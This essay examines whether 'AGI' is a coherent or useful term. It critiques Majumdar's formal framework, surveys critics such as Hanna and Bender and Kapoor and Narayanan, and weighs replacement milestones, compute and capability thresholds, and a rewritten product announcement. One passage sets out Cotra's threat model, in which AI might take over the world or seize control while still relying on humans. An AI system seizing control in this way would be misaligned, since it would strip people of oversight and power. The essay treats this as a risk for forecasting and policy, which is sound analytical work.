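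Some people reply that the intelligence is already there and only the harness is missing. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, doubts this, because some of the gaps seem to be in basic skills. He adds that building the right harness is a large part of the challenge, so AGI doesn't exist until someone has built it. That seems right for anyone who wants to know what AI can do now, though a forecaster should care a lot whether the missing part is a new kind of model or a few months of programming.

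The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a more sympathetic explanation for the confusion. He compares AGI to the Bay Area as a driving destination. A driver leaving Chicago only needs to know that it is in the west. Near Sacramento, the driver has to choose between San Francisco and San Jose, and the passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived. By this analogy, "AGI" can be a useful term while the goal is distant, even if it becomes too vague as the goal gets closer.

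AGI may be what philosophers call a cluster concept, which applies to things that have enough features from a list, although no single feature is essential. "Life" is a plausible example. Living things typically grow, reproduce and use energy. Biologists disagree about whether viruses qualify, but this hasn't held up research on them. However, an engineer designing a probe to look for life on Mars has to choose particular molecules for the instruments to detect. Similarly, researchers could use "AGI" to describe roughly what they are aiming for, but they would need more specific criteria to judge whether they had reached it.

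Toner uses almost the same image as Irving, a "fuzzy cloud" seen from a distance and then from inside, and she agrees that many useful concepts are fuzzy. But she thinks a fuzzy word only helps if listeners know which direction the speaker is pointing, and that from inside the cloud they no longer do. She dates the problem to 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but still well below human level in most ways.

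Toner seems to be right about announcements and forecasts, but research is a harder case. A scientist who says "I work on AGI" still conveys an interest in broad ability, and colleagues can ask for details. But "I work on systems that learn on the job" is much more informative and only a few words longer.

### Does "general" mean anything without a list of tasks?

The charge of incoherence is the most serious because a better definition could not answer it. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the most formal version of the case. Majumdar treats AGI as a relation instead of a property that a system has by itself, and writes it as

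$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

- $A$ is the system.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks it might face.
- $\mu$ (mu) is the distribution of tasks, which gives each task a probability of coming up.
- $\Pi$ (pi) is the rule for scoring performance, here from 0 to 1.
- $B$ is the budget of computing, memory, time, practice and tools.

To count as AGI, the system has to meet nine conditions. The most important is breadth:

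$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

For a task $\tau$ (tau) drawn at random according to $\mu$, the system must reach the pass mark $\theta$ (theta) with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ (delta) is the highest failure rate allowed. The other eight conditions cover abilities such as learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, using tools and judging the system's own chances of success.

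Majumdar's main theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and puts all the probability first on one and then on the other. This makes the proof too easy, because a distribution with only one task has no breadth. The proof also doesn't address some of the nine conditions. For example, doing well at a single task doesn't show that experience of earlier tasks helped. But the conclusion is surely correct, and less extreme cases support it. In the imaginary country with 60 drivers, 30 accountants and 10 lawyers, the driving software did most of the work measured by hours, but only a third of it measured by wages.

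Generality can still be real even if it depends on the choice of tasks. Whether someone is a good all-round athlete also depends on the choice of events. The decathlon fixes ten events and a points table, and a version with more throwing would have different champions. But an athlete who would do well under almost any sensible choice of events is a good all-rounder, without the qualifier "relative to the decathlon". Majumdar's framework allows for this, because a speaker may name a class of distributions instead of a single one. For example, a company could claim that its system outperforms people whether jobs are weighted by hours, wages or number of workers.

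Majumdar's summary overstates the theorem on fragility. According to the summary, "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but the theorem requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate $\delta$. Suppose a system may fail at 5% of tasks and actually fails at 3%. Moving one percentage point of probability from tasks it can do to tasks it can't raises its failure rate to 4%, so it still qualifies. Only a shift of more than two percentage points would disqualify it. A tiny change can disqualify only a system that is exactly at the limit, which is a case of ordinary vagueness.

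A related theorem is wrong as stated. According to the theorem, a system can't be robust if a change to the tasks, such as rewording them, makes it noticeably worse at even a small share of them. But the condition for robustness allows such cases up to a set limit. If the limit is 5% and rewording noticeably hurts performance on 1% of tasks, the system still meets the condition. The proof works only when the limit is zero.

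Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no computer program can reliably certify which systems are AGI. Under this theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. The theorem depends on some programs running forever, but Majumdar's systems have limited budgets, so they always stop. With a finite list of tasks, a checker could in principle try them all. Even if the argument worked, it would rule out only a perfect checker for all possible systems. Testing one system is much easier. If it passes 970 out of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from $\mu$, its true success rate is very probably between about 96% and 98%.

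For the same reason, Majumdar goes too far in concluding that a system can't improve itself by certifying its own generality. A system could improve without that certification by testing each new version on a sample of tasks and keeping the better one, much as human researchers do.

The term is still useful, but "A is AGI" and "AGI by 2030" are incomplete if the speaker gives no idea of the tasks, the pass mark or the budget. Majumdar calls such dates category errors, but that criticism applies only when the forecaster leaves those details out. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes them, so Majumdar could have little objection to it.

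Goldfeder and colleagues see a different incoherence. They deny that people are general, so they reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent. But "general" seldom means "universal" in ordinary English. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner doesn't do heart surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues, like Majumdar, also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Nearly all of those problems are patternless noise that nobody wants to solve, so the theorem is a good argument against universal ability but gives little reason to doubt broad ability on real-world problems.

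### Can a meaningful word still do harm?

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term a "vague signifier", but their main complaint is that promises of AGI help executives collect billions of dollars, some of it public, while avoiding accountability. They cite, for example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said the world shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also think such promises helped motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate then removed.

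Schmidt's argument deserves criticism, since it excuses definite harm today with a benefit that has no date. But several of Hanna and Bender's other examples are about "AI" rather than "AGI", such as the suggestion by California's governor that AI could help with traffic and homelessness. They also note that "AI" inspired the same awe until marketers overused the term. If everyone stopped saying "AGI", another word would probably replace it. In the Stargate announcement, which they quote, the investor Masayoshi Son was already promising superintelligence as the next step.

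Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words, which is hard to reconcile with the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents found. But someone can accept that language models have become very capable and still agree with Hanna and Bender that officials should ask who benefits from a promise.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends the complaint to people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, because their warnings, like the industry's boasts, support the idea that AI has supreme abilities. The warnings do support that idea, but they can be good publicity for AI companies and still be correct, so the complaint doesn't help anyone decide whether the danger is real.

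Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are concerned with what the goal does to science. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** A shared word makes people believe they share a goal.
- **Bad science.** Researchers can't refute a claim about a concept that nobody has pinned down, and they can present almost any result as progress towards it.
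- **Presumed neutrality.** Choosing which abilities count is partly a political or ethical decision, but it looks like a technical one.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, fashion or luck determines the goal, as when OpenAI ties AGI to economic value.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the decision gets harder later.
- **Exclusion.** A few rich companies set the goal for technology that is supposed to serve everyone.

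The illusion of consensus is the trap most clearly due to the word itself. The others would mostly remain without it. Researchers chase top scores on many benchmarks that have nothing to do with AGI, and large models would still be too expensive for most universities if their makers called them something else. This is consistent with the argument of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who claim only that AGI aggravates the traps.

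They also respond to the suggestion that researchers should just define AGI better. They concede that Morris and colleagues avoid the illusion of consensus, and say they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids all six traps. But they think people value AGI largely because it gives the whole field one unifying goal, whereas they want many specific goals. They also expect the cultural associations of "intelligence" and "generality" to outlast any careful definition. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is a worthier aim than a test score, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so it seems unlikely to avoid the illusion of consensus.

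Kapoor and Narayanan are less bothered by the vagueness because they think nothing important depends on when AGI arrives, however one defines it. The first nuclear weapon was a milestone, they argue, because nobody could doubt the explosion and it affected the war almost immediately. AGI's arrival would be neither as obvious nor as quick to have an effect. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, since businesses had to reorganise, train people and develop products. A company's declaration of AGI would therefore give other businesses and governments no reason to act.

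Kapoor and Narayanan also separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do, such as spending money or giving orders. In their view, people don't automatically lose control at any level of capability, because they can keep refusing to hand over power. The most common definitions of AGI also don't show how close AI is to improving itself without limit. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is unlikely but worth an early-warning system.

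Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that declaring AGI has no consequences was too strong when they made it in May 2025, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still had an AGI clause. But a declaration mattered only because the two companies had put the term in their contract, and they have since made their agreement independent of it. A more serious disagreement concerns speed. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay the use of AI inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability exists. Most industries may well take decades, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, but AI companies are lightly regulated, open to new technology and already trying to automate their own research. If the largest early effects occur there, the slow spread of electricity through factories is a poor guide to how soon they will arrive.

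Sloan shares some of the critics' suspicions but recommends the opposite remedy. He thinks the industry may prefer a goal that keeps receding, because it can always ask for a bit more money and electricity to reach it. So he proposes to congratulate the companies on having already built AGI and then ask them, "What now?" They could then no longer use the excuse that utopia is almost here. But this would also give their marketing departments the endorsement they want, and Huang's announcement suggests that companies no longer need much encouragement to claim they have achieved AGI.

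### What could replace it?

The word has several jobs, so the proposed replacements are good for different things.

| Replacement | Best use | Can anyone check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Tracking progress | Only with an agreed list of tasks |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Forecasting whether AI could do without people | Yes, because AI is still far from it |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Choosing what to research | No |
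| Compute threshold | Deciding which models a law covers | Yes, even before training has finished |
| Capability threshold | Deciding when to add safeguards | Partly, through tests that stand in for the real danger |

Graded levels such as those of Morris and colleagues handle vagueness well because they replace one disputed threshold with several. They help less with ambiguity, since a finer scale of performance won't satisfy someone who thinks AGI is about efficient learning.

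Toner prefers narrower milestones. She thinks people mostly use "AGI" either to predict that the world will change abruptly or to say that AI still has a long way to go. She recommends that people predicting an abrupt change name what would cause it. Fully automated AI research could lead to an explosion of progress, AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses, and conscious AI would raise the question of how people should treat it. She suggests that people who think AI has a long way to go say just that, or use "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but still far enough away to point at. One of her readers objects that people have already begun to misuse that word too. This fits Irving's comparison, which implies that any distant destination will blur as we approach it.

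Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, which could keep going if all humans died, is the most fully described of these milestones. She traces the necessary work down to mining quartz pure enough for chips. She chose this milestone because she wants to know whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. The milestone also depends on whether people have actually put AI in charge of the mines and factories, which she considers an advantage. Anyone who expects that to take decades after AI is capable of running them has a real disagreement with her that the word "AGI" would have hidden.

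However, this milestone would come too late to serve as a warning. Cotra advises against waiting for it before taking precautions, since AIs might seize control while they still relied on people for physical work. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how much the AIs still need the remaining humans. It would therefore be unclear exactly when the milestone had been reached, although it is much less ambiguous than AGI.

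Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new research goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such an AI could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure such an AI by how quickly it learns. They expect many specialised systems instead of one that does everything, and would use different systems for protein folding and laundry.

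Their proposal has trouble meeting their requirement that progress be measurable. They admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful. They fault OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" has no fixed list either. Learning speed also doesn't settle which system is ahead. Suppose one AI learns 90 of 100 tasks in an hour each and never learns the other ten, while another learns all 100 but needs a week for each. To rank them, we have to decide how much breadth matters, which was the original problem with AGI.

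Laws mostly avoid the word and use the amount of computing that went into a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, while California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

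$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. It is over the European threshold and under the Californian one. A developer can do this calculation before training starts and a regulator can check it, which is more than anyone can say for "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

But computing power is only a stand-in for what legislators care about. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for what happens after training. Ten thousand copies of a model working together for days can do things that one copy can't, even though the model took the same number of operations to train either way.

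Company safety policies therefore tend to use capability thresholds. In 2025, one threshold in OpenAI's policy was giving novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, and one in Anthropic's was fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's threshold is narrow and tied to a specific danger. Anthropic's has some of the same problems as AGI on a smaller scale, because someone has to decide what such a researcher's work includes and how well the AI must do it. But the people making that decision employ such researchers and can watch them work.

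Several thresholds also fit the risks better than a single one. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in its discussions of AGI risk broadly agreed that the dangers don't depend on one technological milestone. They expect the dangers to grow as systems reason better, act more autonomously and contribute more to research and planning. A system could reach the threshold for helping with weapons years before it could run an office, and a government waiting for AGI would miss that earlier threshold.

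### Rewriting a "15-minute AGI" announcement

Suppose an imaginary company launches an office agent with this announcement:

> Meet Clerk, the world's first 15-minute AGI. Give it any 15-minute job and it works reliably, like a colleague.

In more specific terms, it might read:

> Clerk answers customers' emails, reconciles invoices and arranges meetings. We tested it on 100 new tasks of each kind, each of which takes an experienced office worker about 15 minutes. Working alone, it completed 93 of the emails, 64 of the invoices and 86 of the meetings to a standard our clients accepted. We then tried it on ten other kinds of office work, chosen at random, and it reached an 80% success rate on four of them. It can't take phone calls, and it doesn't retain corrections from one week to the next. Its abilities are below the level at which our safety policy requires extra safeguards.

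A customer can now see that Clerk is good at emails and that someone has to check the invoices, which its overall success rate of 81% would not have shown. Dropping the word "reliably" helps, because Sequoia Capital used it for a trend based on succeeding half the time. The rewrite also splits "AGI" into separate claims about breadth, memory and danger, so the company could report an improvement in one of them alone without arguing about whether Clerk had become more of an AGI.

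The rewrite is much longer, and journalists will shorten it. "Clerk gets 81% of office tasks right" would be a misleading headline too, because it leaves out the ten other kinds of work, but a reader could discover the mistake by looking up the test. The rewrite also makes it harder to compare Clerk with its competitors, since each company can choose the three kinds of work its agent does best. If someone measured "15-minute AGI" in Ngo's sense, it would hold every company to the same standard.

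The original announcement also implies an ambition that investors, employees and worried outsiders may want to know about. The company can state that separately as a goal, so that readers don't mistake it for something Clerk can already do: "We want Clerk to be able to learn any office job within a month."
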